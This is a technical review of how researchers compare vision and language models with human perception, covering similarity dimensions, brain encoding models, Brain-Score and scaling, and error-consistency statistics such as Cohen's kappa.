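Suppose a dog has the value 2 and a cat 1.5 on a dimension for animals, a candelabra has 2 on a dimension for metal, and all other values are zero. The similarity of dog and cat is then 2 × 1.5 = 3, and the other two pairs have similarity 0. Since exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(0) is 1, the formula predicts that people will pair the dog with the cat about 20.1 / (20.1 + 1 + 1) = 91% of the time.

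The algorithm adjusts the values step by step to make the choices people made more probable. A penalty pulls values toward zero unless they help to predict choices, and dimensions used for very few objects drop out. Values can't be negative, so one dimension can't cancel another, and an object's description resembles a list of its properties. *VICE* (2022), the version that Muttenthaler and colleagues used, also estimates the uncertainty of each value and uses it to decide which dimensions to keep.

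People name the finished dimensions by looking at the objects with the highest values on each one. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists the names for the 66 human dimensions, which include "metallic or artificial", "food-related", "red" and "tubular".

Muttenthaler and colleagues used 45 such dimensions to find where networks and people disagree. They kept only the triplets that the dimensions predicted correctly, so a perfect score was possible, and sorted them by the dimension that contributed most to the chosen pair. Networks did well on triplets about food and animals but badly on those about sports and royal objects, especially if they were trained only on ImageNet. People group a ball and a racket by how they use them, even though the two look quite different. Training on photographs with object labels may do little to teach networks such groupings.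 The image–text networks and ViT-G/14 did much better than the rest on sports-related triplets.

These two kinds of network also made almost no errors on triplets where the dimensions predicted near-unanimous human choices, so their remaining shortfall must come mostly from triplets where the best answer is less obvious. They weren't ahead on every concept, though. For vehicles, the original distances of image–text networks were among the worst, and some ResNets trained on ImageNet were the best.

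### Visual and semantic dimensions

Researchers can treat a network as another participant and learn dimensions from its choices in the same way. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* does this for VGG-16, using 20 million triplets drawn from 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects. The network's choices came from its last hidden layer, which has 4,096 units. The procedure produced 70 dimensions from these choices and 68 from the 4.7 million human choices.

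Two experts then rated each dimension as visual, semantic, mixed or unclear, without knowing whether it came from people or a network. Visual dimensions, such as roundness, describe how things look, and semantic ones, such as food, describe what things are or what people use them for. Semantic dimensions clearly dominated in people, while visual and mixed ones dominated in VGG-16. Four other networks also leaned toward visual dimensions, though CLIP did so less than VGG-16. Because such ratings are partly subjective, the researchers repeated the comparison using a language model's representations of meaning and found a similar pattern.

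VGG-16's similarity table correlated at .55 with the human one. The best-matching pairs of dimensions correlated at up to .80, and the others matched progressively less well.

Dimensions that look alike in a model and in people can still cover different objects. VGG-16 has a dimension that seems to represent animals, judging by the photographs with the highest values on it. But some animals have very low values on this dimension, while cages, mesh and various natural objects have high ones. A researcher who looked only at the top photographs would have concluded that the network and people share an animal dimension.

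The difference also affects choices. The researchers removed one dimension at a time and recalculated the predicted choice to find which dimension mattered most for each triplet. In a sizable share of cases, VGG-16 and people chose the same odd one out based on different dimensions, which odd-one-out accuracy still counts as agreement.

### Language and multimodal models

*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite imbalance in chat systems. The researchers collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from each of two systems. They gave Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 the THINGS photographs and gave ChatGPT-3.5, which can't process images, descriptions of them. They kept 66 dimensions for each system to match the number already found for people, so the equal numbers aren't evidence of similarity.

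Like people, both chat systems had dimensions for animals, food, electronics and transport. Only people had dimensions for white, red, black, tubular shapes and grids. The systems instead had dimensions for narrower categories, such as vegetables, headwear and livestock. Some of their dimensions reflected color or shape, but these features were less pronounced than in people. The chat systems' dimensions were therefore less visual than people's, whereas VGG-16's were more visual.

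The study tested how well each set of 66 dimensions predicted new choices from the same source. The dimensions predicted 56.7% of ChatGPT's choices, 63.4% of Gemini's and 64.1% of people's. These percentages don't measure how often the models agree with people.

Du and colleagues compared models' answers with their internal representations more directly, using two open models and 48 objects. For each model, they built one similarity table from its stated choices and another from distances between its internal representations, then correlated both with the human table. For Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model, the correlation was .70 for choices but only .42 for representations. For Llama 3.1, a text model, the correlations were .51 and .49. A vision-language model can therefore give fairly human-like answers even when distances between its representations follow human judgments much less closely.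 This may also help explain why the chat systems looked so unlike VGG-16, since Du and colleagues analyzed the chat systems' answers but derived VGG-16's choices from its internal activations.

The Chinese Academy of Sciences (2025) reports that, in a study involving several of its institutes, multimodal models matched human choice patterns better than the other language models did. All of these models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026, so the figures don't show how closely current chat systems agree with people.

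### Similarity in learning

People use similarity to generalize from a few examples, so a human-like representation should also help to predict how people learn. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (Demircan, Saanum et al., 2023) tested this with 86 representations. In one task, 91 people decided over 120 trials which of two dinosaurs would like the object in a photograph, and were told each time whether they were right. In the other, 82 people chose between two photographs on each of 60 trials and then saw how many points each was worth. The right answers depended on a single THINGS dimension, which was how metallic, food-related or animal-related the object was. No photograph appeared twice, so memorizing answers couldn't help.

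For each representation, the researchers trained a simple linear model on the earlier trials and had it predict the next one. They then measured how well these predictions accounted for the person's choices, including the wrong ones. CLIP models took the top seven places in the first task and the top six in the second. They even did better than the THINGS dimensions that had generated the right answers, which was possible because people made errors.

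A representation's similarity to the THINGS dimensions, measured by CKA, was the strongest predictor of a good fit (a correlation of .67). Those dimensions come from human odd-one-out choices, so this result connects the two kinds of behavior. The number of training images (.52), model size (.48) and, less strongly, the separation between object classes (.29) also predicted a good fit.

The result for size conflicts with what Muttenthaler and colleagues found. They looked for an effect of size among networks trained on ImageNet, whereas the 86 representations came from models whose training data varied widely. Larger models tend to be trained on more data, so the apparent effect of size may be an effect of the data.

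CLIP's lead could also come from data quantity, since CLIP models learn from some of the largest collections. Demircan and colleagues compared models that other researchers had trained on the same collection of images, with CLIP's objective, SimCLR's or both. At every model size, CLIP predicted human choices better than SimCLR, and models trained with both objectives did best. Data quantity is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, although captions give CLIP information that SimCLR never receives. The SimCLR models separated object classes better and were closer to the THINGS dimensions. Both properties were associated with a better fit across the full set of models, but neither can explain CLIP's advantage here.

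### Dimensions that recur across models

A few networks share some dimensions with people, but it is unclear whether most networks do and whether they share the same ones. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) took 162 vision models and reduced each model's similarities among 22,248 THINGS photographs to 50 non-negative dimensions. For every pair of models, they matched the dimensions one to one and measured how well each match agreed. A dimension's universality is its average agreement with its matches in all the other models, corrected for chance.

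Universality ranged from almost zero to .54. Two analyses of the same model typically agreed at .84, so even the most universal dimensions were far from identical across models. But they were much easier to understand than the least universal ones. Online raters viewed the 64 photographs with the highest values on each of 1,059 dimensions. They found no common theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% had a semantic theme, sometimes combined with a visual one.

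The shared dimensions were also closer to human judgment. The more universal half of each model's dimensions matched human odd-one-out choices 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the more specific half. Both figures are low, partly because each uses only half of a model's dimensions. Models with higher average universality also tended to predict human choices better, with a correlation of .76. Universality was not reliably related to model size or ImageNet accuracy, and no single choice of design, objective or training data accounted for it.

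These results suggest why original distances match human judgments less closely than fitted ones. Mahner and colleagues found that idiosyncratic dimensions contribute as much to a model's own similarities as universal ones. Distances computed from all the features therefore give the idiosyncratic dimensions full weight, while a transformation fitted to human choices can reduce that weight.

### The effect of context

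All the models so far assign each photograph one fixed representation, but people's similarity judgments change with context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. The dog seems to be the odd one out because the other two are vehicles. When people also see a picture of a deer, they choose the canoe instead, because the dog and cart pictures both contain animals.

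The researchers used an existing dataset in which participants saw one photograph surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. They treated the central photograph as context and grouped the two chosen photographs with a rejected one, which became the odd one out. Their model uses the context photograph to reweight directions in a network's representation before comparing the other three. For comparison, they also fitted a model that applies the same transformation in every context.

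| Network | Original | Fixed transformation | Context-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| SigLIP | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| ViT | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |

DINOv2 learned from images alone, SigLIP from images with text, and ViT from labels. Context added 7 to 10 percentage points beyond the fixed transformation. It added about as much in versions of the three networks already trained toward human judgments with AligNet (Google DeepMind, 2025). Those versions reached 67.2% to 68.7%.

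Part of the gain may come from how the researchers built the triplets. In each one, a participant had chosen two of the pictures as similar to the context photograph, but not the third. A model could therefore do well by rejecting the picture least like the context photograph, without changing how it relates the other two to each other. The fixed transformation can't do this because it never receives the context photograph. Born and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the two chosen pictures resemble each other, which the original task didn't require.

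The 68.7% doesn't show that these networks have passed the human ceiling, even though it is higher than the THINGS maximum of 67.2%, because the pictures, the context and the way of forming triplets all differ. Only one person answered each ImageNet trial, so the researchers had to pool trials whose photographs belonged to the same classes to estimate a maximum. That treats two photographs of different dogs as interchangeable and may count real differences between photographs as disagreement between people. Among the networks tested on THINGS, the best were about six percentage points below the estimated maximum, even after fitting.

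## Do models that predict brain activity process images as people do?

Many networks predict activity in the visual cortex fairly well, including networks that differ greatly in size, design and training. A good prediction is therefore weak evidence that a network processes images as a person does. Researchers usually make these predictions by fitting an encoding model, which maps the activations in a network layer to recorded brain responses.

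### Encoding models and noise correction

Most of the recordings come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) in people or from electrodes implanted in macaque monkeys. fMRI tracks changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. The electrodes record the activity of single neurons or small groups of them. Researchers concentrate on the ventral stream, a series of brain areas involved in recognizing objects. It runs from V1, which responds to simple features such as edges, through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where many neurons respond to complex shapes and objects.

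Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, follow the usual procedure. They show a network and a brain the same images and predict the response of each voxel or electrode as a weighted sum of the activations in one layer:

ŷ(i) = b + Σₖ wₖ fₖ(i)

Here fₖ(i) is the activation of unit *k* for image *i*, wₖ is its weight, and b is a constant. This resembles the reweighting that Peterson and colleagues used, except that the target is a brain response instead of a similarity rating. A layer often has more units than there are images, so an unrestricted fit could reproduce the training responses almost perfectly, including their noise. Ridge regression guards against this by choosing the weights that minimize

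Σᵢ (y(i) − ŷ(i))² + α Σₖ wₖ²

where y(i) is the measured response. The second term penalizes large weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers then predict the responses to images left out of the fitting and correlate these predictions with the measured responses.

No model can predict the random noise in a recording, so researchers divide the model's correlation with the recording by a noise ceiling, the highest correlation that the recording's reliability allows. They estimate this ceiling from repeated showings of the same image. The average ceiling was .98 for one large set of macaque recordings, .51 for fMRI responses to THINGS photographs, and .30 for the noisiest set of scalp recordings. A raw correlation of .30 would become .31 in the first case, .59 in the second and about 1 in the third. When a recording is noisy, a small error in the estimated ceiling can change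 the final score considerably.

An encoding model also tests only whether a network's features predict brain activity, not the reverse. The fit can give near-zero weights to features that don't help predict any voxel, so a network can have many features with no counterpart in the brain and still score almost as well. RSA without fitting is stricter in this respect, because every feature affects the distances between images.

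### What Brain-Score combines

Brain-Score is a public leaderboard for such comparisons. Anyone can submit a model, which the site then tests on private data from dozens of experiments on brains and behavior, according to Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) averaged models' scores on five of these tests.

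| Test | Images | Primate data | What the model must predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 315 textures | 102 neurons | responses to left-out images |
| V2 | 315 textures | 103 neurons | responses to left-out images |
| V4 | 2,560 | 88 electrodes | responses to left-out images |
| IT | 2,560 | 168 electrodes | responses to left-out images |
| Behavior | 240 | object-recognition choices | which objects are confused with which |

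Each score is a correlation divided by its maximum possible value. For the behavioral test, the researchers first train a simple classifier on the network's features for 2,160 other labeled images. Four fifths of the average comes from neural recordings, so a model can rank highly without behaving much like a person. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the ventral stream, had a high Brain-Score but did not make especially human-like errors.

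### Accuracy and brain prediction

Early results suggested that simply building better classifiers would produce better models of the brain. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) compared networks with a biologically plausible layered design. The better a network categorized objects, the better it predicted responses in inferior temporal (IT) cortex. In a later Brain-Score analysis, ImageNet accuracy and IT prediction had a correlation of .92, although the relation was weaker among the most accurate networks.

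In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) reported that the relation had since reversed. Across 135 networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to predict IT activity less well. A small ConvNeXt network with 74.3% accuracy predicted the recordings as well as a much larger ResNet with 84.9%. The recordings showed which parts of an image drove the neurons, but in highly accurate networks, the units that best fitted the recordings often responded to the background.

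These recordings covered only 28 images, 14 for each of two monkeys, and the electrodes were in regions located by their response to faces. But Linsley and colleagues found the same decline in three Brain-Score datasets. They also trained six networks to rely on image regions that people had marked as important, which significantly improved the predictions. This suggests that the networks' training had limited their predictions more than their design had.

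In the 2025 paper, Linsley and colleagues place the turning point on Brain-Score at about 70% ImageNet accuracy, where the best models explained roughly half of the variation in IT responses. They also tested hundreds of published networks on a standard set of recordings. EVA-02, a 2023 network that is more accurate than people on ImageNet, predicted IT about as well as MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019. Among the more accurate networks, the amount of training data, the number of layers or weights, and the type of network did not explain which ones predicted the brain better. The trend lines follow the best brain predictor at each level of accuracy, however, so they don't describe the typical model.

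### The effect of scale

Published networks differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to find the cause of such a trend. Gokce and Schrimpf therefore trained more than 600 networks themselves, varying the design, the size and the number of training images. They summarized the effect of computing power with two fitted curves:

neural alignment = .48 − .55 C^(−0.16)

behavioral alignment = 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06)

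C is the computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations. The first curve levels off at .48, less than half the possible maximum. The second approaches 1, but slowly. Ten times as much computation closes only about 13% of the remaining gap, and halving the gap would take roughly 100,000 times as much. Predicting perfect behavioral alignment therefore requires extrapolating far beyond the networks tested.

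Adding training images improved alignment more than enlarging the network did. Gokce and Schrimpf estimate that the best use of ten times the computing power, for overall alignment, is to train on about five times as many images with a network only twice as large. The images had to be varied, since training on handwritten digits barely improved alignment. Convolutional and recurrent networks aligned better when data were scarce, but the other designs largely caught up as the data increased.

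In 2026, Gokce and colleagues extended this work to eight datasets, including macaque recordings, human fMRI, and two methods that measure brain signals from outside the head, electroencephalography (EEG) and magnetoencephalography (MEG). Alignment leveled off in all of them. Large published models, including CLIP and DINOv3, fell on the same flattening curves even though the researchers had not used them to fit the curves. The trend was less clear with RSA and CKA unless the researchers first fitted the network's features to the brain responses.

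The 2026 study only partly contradicts the reported decline in brain alignment above 70% accuracy. Among ImageNet-trained networks with at least 40% accuracy, accuracy and average brain alignment correlated at .67. Because this range starts far below 70%, gains among the weaker networks could hide a decline among the stronger ones. The large published models give better evidence against a general decline, since their alignment scores leveled off. Whether alignment declines or levels off, researchers shouldn't expect a still more accurate classifier to be a much better model of the visual cortex.

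Training directly on brain recordings improved alignment only slightly. Gokce and colleagues adjusted a vision transformer by training it alternately on ImageNet labels and neural responses. Its average alignment rose from .529 to .535, and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. Shuffling the recordings so that they no longer matched the images lowered alignment, which indicates that the small gain came from real information about the brain.

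Changes to the encoding model made a larger difference. The score rose steadily with the number of image–response pairs used to fit the weights. Replacing the linear map with one based on attention, partly shared across subjects, raised the average score from .516 to .527, and the score on the large macaque dataset from .801 to .846. The vision model itself didn't change, so two studies can report different scores for the same network because one had more recordings or a more flexible map. Gokce and colleagues acknowledge that better prediction doesn't establish that the mechanisms correspond.

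### Different networks, similar predictions

The convergence of large networks fits earlier results. Storrs and colleagues reported in 2021 that diverse networks all predicted activity in human inferior temporal cortex well after training and fitting, and Conwell and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a large comparison in 2024. This makes it hard to tell from brain prediction which design or training objective is most like human vision.

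Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, looked for dimensions that recur across networks, as Mahner and colleagues did, but compared them with human fMRI data instead of similarity judgments. The recurring dimensions matched the brain best, and reducing a network to fewer than ten of them had little effect on its representational similarity to the brain. A high similarity score may therefore depend on a few dimensions that most trained networks share, and may be a poor measure of the rest of what a network represents.

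A match between the order of a network's layers and the order of the brain's visual areas also does not by itself show that the two process images through the same stages. In *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved*, the first half of a convolutional network's layers predicted V4 better than the later layers did, while the later layers predicted IT better. But St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, trained networks directly on human fMRI from V1 to V4 and found that the resulting representations need not follow this order.

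### Training on a few broad categories

Mehta and Bonner tested whether a much simpler training task than the usual 1,000-category one is enough to make a network resemble the brain. They trained hundreds of networks to sort ImageNet photographs into between 2 and 64 broad classes, and trained the same designs on the 1,000 categories for comparison.

The researchers derived most of the classes from an existing network such as CLIP. They found the direction in which its representations of the photographs varied most, and split the photographs at the median into two classes. In CLIP, this direction separated natural objects from manufactured ones. Splitting along the next two directions gave four and then eight classes, each with roughly 94,000 to 221,000 photographs when CLIP was the source. The new networks started from random weights and received only the class labels.

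Mehta and Bonner used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare the networks' representations with fMRI from eight people, electrode recordings from two macaques, and the THINGS similarity judgments. Networks trained on as few as eight classes matched high-level visual cortex in both species as well as or better than the 1,000-category networks did. They did even better on the similarity judgments. The eight-class network based on CLIP scored higher there than every published model in the comparison, including CLIP itself and DINOv3. Networks trained on broad classes with only 10,000 photographs also beat a 1,000-category network trained on about a million. The main pattern held for a ResNet, a ConvNeXt and a vision transformer.

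Networks trained on classes based on raw pixel values matched the brain less well than an untrained network did. Networks trained on eight classes built by hand from three distinctions (natural or artificial, small or large, indoor or outdoor) matched human visual cortex about as well as those trained on 1,000 categories, and matched similarity judgments better. The handmade classes serve as a control for labels taken from CLIP, which carry some of what CLIP learned from captioned images even though each label contains at most three bits. However, the handmade classes still depend on distinctions that people chose because they matter in human vision.

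Part of the advantage probably comes from RSA's sensitivity to broad groups, as in the earlier four-image example, since a network trained to separate a few large groups will tend to place members of different groups far apart. Mehta and Bonner report that the eight-class network did better for 82% of individual THINGS concepts. But they compared each concept with all the others, most of which belong to different groups, so this figure is weak evidence of agreement within a group.

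The results were more modest with encoding models, which can reweight the features. Networks trained on eight broad classes predicted responses in human high-level cortex nearly as well as networks trained on 1,000 categories, and those trained on 32 classes did equally well. Broad training therefore seems to change how strongly a network weights the main distinctions more than it adds information that helps predict brain activity.

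Training had little effect on how well networks matched early visual areas. The network that best matched macaque V1 was untrained and could not recognize anything. Its convolutional design alone presumably makes it sensitive enough to local patterns to resemble V1.

### Brain activity and one person's perception

A noise ceiling measures how consistent a recording is with itself. To measure agreement between people, Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2025), in *Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization*, correlated the dissimilarity matrices of eight people viewing the same scenes, one brain region at a time. They then compared the same regions with 37 vision and language models. Vision models matched people best in the regions where people agreed most, and agreement between people accounted for 94% of the variation in how well the vision models matched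 them. Some of this reflects signal quality, since people's recordings agreed more in regions with more reliable signals. The result still suggests that vision models capture mainly what different people's brains have in common.

People also differ in how they perceive images, and a model fitted to one person's brain activity might be expected to reflect which images that person sees as alike. *Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments* (Chong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight people who had each arranged the same 100 photographs by similarity. For each person, the researchers had an encoding model fitted to fMRI responses to about 9,000 other photographs. They also took DreamSim, a vision model trained to predict typical human similarity judgments, and reweighted its 1,792 features to fit each person's arrangement. They then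 adjusted the encoding models to follow either the original or the personalized DreamSim. The table gives the average correlation with the person's own judgments. The researchers tested the personalized models on photographs left out of the fitting.

| Source of image similarities | Correlation with own judgments |
|---|---|
| Measured fMRI | .146 |
| Encoding model fitted to fMRI | .192 |
| Original DreamSim | .245 |
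| Encoding model adjusted to original DreamSim | .287 |
| Personalized DreamSim | .314 |
| Encoding model adjusted to personalized DreamSim | .377 |

The encoding model matched a person's judgments better than the fMRI data it was fitted to, probably because its predictions contain less noise, but it did worse than a general model of human similarity built without that person's data. The fMRI data also correlated only weakly with the judgments, so the encoding model isn't the only cause of the mismatch. Arranging photographs may also depend on memory and on decisions about what counts as similar, and activity in the visual cortex would only partly reflect these.

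Chong and colleagues also asked whether people with similar brain responses made similar judgments. For each of the 28 pairs of people, they measured how closely one person's image similarities matched the other's. The encoding models reproduced the pattern across pairs found in measured fMRI very well (a correlation of .82), but their correlation with the pattern in judgments was −.03. The correlation between measured fMRI and judgments was −.19, which was not significant. With only eight people, the two correlations with judgments can't rule out a modest relation.

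Adjusting the encoding models to personalized DreamSim raised their correlation with the pattern in judgments to .51, but their match to the pattern in fMRI was no longer significant. These models also became about 9% less accurate at predicting voxel responses. Adjusting them to the original DreamSim reduced that accuracy by about 7% and did not bring them closer to the differences between people's judgments.

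## How is the overlap between a model's errors and a person's errors measured?

Researchers compare errors using the labels that a person and a model gave to images whose true class is known. How they summarize those labels affects what they learn.

### From classes to single images

The coarsest summary of an observer's errors is a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true class and a column for each label the observer can give. One cell, for example, shows how many images of bears the observer labeled as dogs. Researchers make one table for the person and one for the model, then measure how similar the two tables are.

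A confusion matrix pools all the images of a class, so it doesn't show which images the observer got wrong. Suppose a person and a model each see the same twenty bears, label ten correctly and call the other ten dogs. Their "bear" rows are identical, even if their mistakes fall on entirely different photographs. Correct answers also make the matrices look alike, because two observers who are right 95% of the time have nearly all their counts in the same cells, whatever mistakes they make.

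*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compared people and networks one image at a time. The idea came from David Green, a hearing researcher who argued in the 1960s for what he called "molecular psychophysics". He thought a theory of perception should predict a person's response to each stimulus, not just an average over many. He also expected accuracy to become a poor way of judging such theories as they improved.

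### Error consistency

The person and the model must label the same images, and the researchers record only whether each label is right or wrong. The table gives an invented result for one person and one model on 200 images.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Person wrong | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 110 | 90 | 200 |

The two are both right or both wrong on 90 + 30 = 120 images, so their observed agreement is .60. Some of this agreement would occur even if their errors were unrelated. If p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, unrelated observers are both right on a share p₁p₂ of the images and both wrong on a share (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). The expected agreement is therefore

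c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

which is .75 × .55 + .25 × .45 = .525 in the example. Error consistency is Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960 for agreement between two raters, applied to these right-or-wrong records. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the largest amount there could be:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp) = (.60 − .525) / (1 − .525) = .16

As before, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance agreement. Kappa is negative when the observers agree less often than unrelated observers would.

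Researchers can also find the chance level by simulation. *HumanVQA* (2026), which compares people's and models' answers to questions about pictures, creates 100 artificial responders for each model, with the same accuracy as the model but with errors on random items. The model's disagreement with people divided by these responders' disagreement with people is about 1 − κ, which in the example is .40/.475, or .84.

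Athreya and Malladi rewrite the formula in a way that makes its meaning clearer:

κ = 2 Cov(m, h) / (1 − c_exp)

Here m is 1 for an image the model gets right and 0 for one it gets wrong, and h is the share of people who get that image right. The covariance, Cov, is positive when the model tends to succeed on the images that people find easy. Kappa therefore measures whether the same images are difficult for the model and for people. Despite the name "error consistency", images that both observers get right count as much as images that both get wrong. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this but keep the name, because when observers are accurate, their few errors are the most informative trials.

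When several people have labeled the images, Geirhos and colleagues compute kappa with each person and average the results. Athreya and Malladi compute it once, against the share of people who were right. The choice makes little difference, since the two results were never more than .013 apart for any of their 45 models.

### Limits set by accuracy

Kappa corrects for the agreement that two accuracies produce by chance, but the accuracies still limit its maximum value. In the example, the person gets 40 more images right than the model does, so one must be right and the other wrong on at least 40 of the 200. In general, Geirhos and colleagues show that observed agreement can't exceed 1 − |p₁ − p₂|. Here the limit is .80, so the highest possible kappa is (.80 − .525)/.475, or about .58, and a kappa of .16 is a little over a quarter of that.

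Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, derive a limit that depends only on the size of the gap, d:

κ ≤ (1 − d)² / (1 + d²)

For a gap of 20 percentage points, this gives an upper limit of .62. A pair can reach it only if the two accuracies are 40% and 60%, so the limit in the example is slightly lower.

When a person and a model differ greatly in accuracy, kappa can tell us almost nothing about how much their errors overlap. In the line-drawing experiment that Geirhos and colleagues analyzed, one participant got 89% of the images right and ResNet-50 got 14%, so the highest kappa this pair could have reached is about .04. The gap in accuracy is itself an important difference, but a kappa near zero adds very little information beyond it.

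*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) describes how kappa behaves at extreme accuracies. If only one observer gets every image right, kappa is zero, because the observed and expected agreement both equal the other observer's accuracy. If both get every image right, the formula divides zero by zero. The same problems arise when one or both observers get every image wrong. Kappa is therefore hard to interpret near either end of the accuracy scale, even when the two accuracies match.

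These limits also apply to whole benchmarks. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) calculated, for each level of accuracy, the highest error consistency any model could have with the human participants in a large benchmark of altered photographs. This limit peaks at .674, at an accuracy of 67%, and approaches zero as accuracy approaches 100%. A model whose accuracy keeps rising towards 100% must therefore eventually become less consistent with people on this measure. The peak is higher than the average error consistency between pairs of people because an artificial set of answers can fit the group as a whole, and so agree with each member better than the members agree with one another.

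### Kappa as a share of copied responses

Klein and colleagues interpret kappa by imagining an observer who sometimes copies another. On each image, this observer repeats the other's result, right or wrong, with probability p_copy, and is otherwise right or wrong at random. When the two observers are equally accurate, kappa equals p_copy. A kappa of .40 then means that the results match as they would if one observer had copied the other on 40% of the images and answered independently on the rest. The copied share represents whatever makes the two succeed and fail together, since real models don't copy in this way.

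If the accuracies differ, the relation has an extra factor:

κ = p_copy × [1 − p₁² − (1 − p₁)²] / (1 − c_exp)

where p₁ is the accuracy of the observer being copied. With the person in that role, the factor in the example is .375/.475, or .79, and the copied share is .20. A model that copied the person's result on a fifth of the images and had an even chance on the others would on average produce exactly the counts in the table. If the person copied the model instead, the share would be .15, so the interpretation depends on who is supposed to copy whom.

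This factor makes it risky to use kappa to compare models of different accuracy. Suppose a second model also copies the person on a fifth of the images but is right on 90% of the others. Its accuracy is 87% and its kappa is .24, while the first model's kappa is .16, even though both models copy the person equally often. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend choosing images that people get right half the time. The factor is then 1, so kappa equals the share of images on which the model copies the person, whatever the model's accuracy.

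### How many images are needed

Another set of 200 images would give a somewhat different kappa. Klein and colleagues use bootstrapping to estimate how different. They draw 200 images at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and recompute kappa. After doing this thousands of times, they report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

This range can be wide. In simulations with a true kappa of .5 and two equally accurate observers, the range still spanned about .2 with 400 images. It was wider for observers with near-perfect or near-zero accuracy. With few images, kappa estimates for these observers also tended to be too low, because some random draws contain no errors by one observer, which makes kappa zero.

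Formulas can give a rough interval for kappa without resampling. Statisticians later found Cohen's original formula to be wrong, though Geirhos and colleagues note that many publications still use it. The corrected formula gives an interval of about .03 to .28 for the 200-image example, so the true kappa could be nearly twice the estimate or so low that the model and the person share almost no difficulty. Klein and colleagues reanalyzed two benchmarks and found that many reported differences between models were too small to be reliable.

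They advise collecting at least 1,000 trials from each observer, where a trial is one label for one image. The interval shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so a width of .2 at 400 trials would become about .13 at 1,000. They also suggest aiming for an accuracy of about 75%, and no more than 90%. This doesn't quite fit their recommendation that people should get half the images right, but it is a practical compromise that avoids ceiling effects and keeps participants motivated. At 75%, however, kappa again depends partly on the model's accuracy, as it did for the two copying models.

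More trials don't help if people's errors have little to do with vision. Many of these experiments show each image for only a fifth of a second. Wolff and colleagues point out that with longer viewing, people make fewer mistakes, and a larger share of them come from lapses of attention or pressing the wrong key. Such errors are largely random, so no model can be expected to share them. Kappa between people would rise if all participants saw the images in the same order and grew tired, because their errors would cluster on the last images. Geirhos and colleagues recommend shuffling the order for each participant.

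### Agreement on the wrong label

Kappa counts a joint error as agreement even if a person called the bear a dog and the model called it a truck. All 30 joint errors in the example could be of this kind. Xu and colleagues (2025) propose a second measure for images that both the person and the model get wrong. They compare it to marking an exam, where two students choosing the same wrong option may reveal a shared misunderstanding or an ambiguous question.

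Misclassification agreement uses only the images that both observers get wrong. It applies Cohen's kappa again, this time to the labels themselves:

MA = (q_obs − q_exp) / (1 − q_exp), with q_exp = Σₖ aₖbₖ

Here q_obs is the share of joint errors on which the two labels match. For each label k, aₖ is the share of joint errors to which the person gave that label, and bₖ is the same share for the model. Suppose the person and the model give the same wrong label on 12 of their 30 joint errors, so q_obs is .40. If both spread their wrong labels evenly over the same ten categories, q_exp is 10 × .1 × .1 = .10. Misclassification agreement is then (.40 − .10)/(1 − .10), or .33.

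This figure is even less certain than the kappa of .16, because it comes from 30 images instead of 200. A rough 95% interval runs from .14 to .53. A researcher would need about 2,700 images to collect 400 joint errors at the same rate. Joint errors are rarer when the observers are more accurate, like the two in the earlier example who were each right on 95% of images.

Xu and colleagues compared error consistency and misclassification agreement on pairs of people and models labeling distorted photographs. Pairs with high error consistency but low misclassification agreement came mostly from severely distorted sets of images, on which both observers had low accuracy. Pairs with the reverse pattern came mostly from sets on which accuracy was high. Each measure can therefore be misleading by itself. Misclassification agreement is also less informative when images are so distorted that people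 guess, because many of the joint errors are then guesses.

The formula also gives credit only for an exact match. If a person calls a bear a dog, a model that calls it a cat gets no more credit than one that calls it a book, even though the difference between cats and books motivated the measure. In addition, the chance correction does not account for the true class. If both observers call every missed bear a dog and every missed truck a car, the score is 1, but this agreement could come entirely from how they generally mislabel bears and trucks, without any shared response to particular photographs.

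### Comparing errors by class

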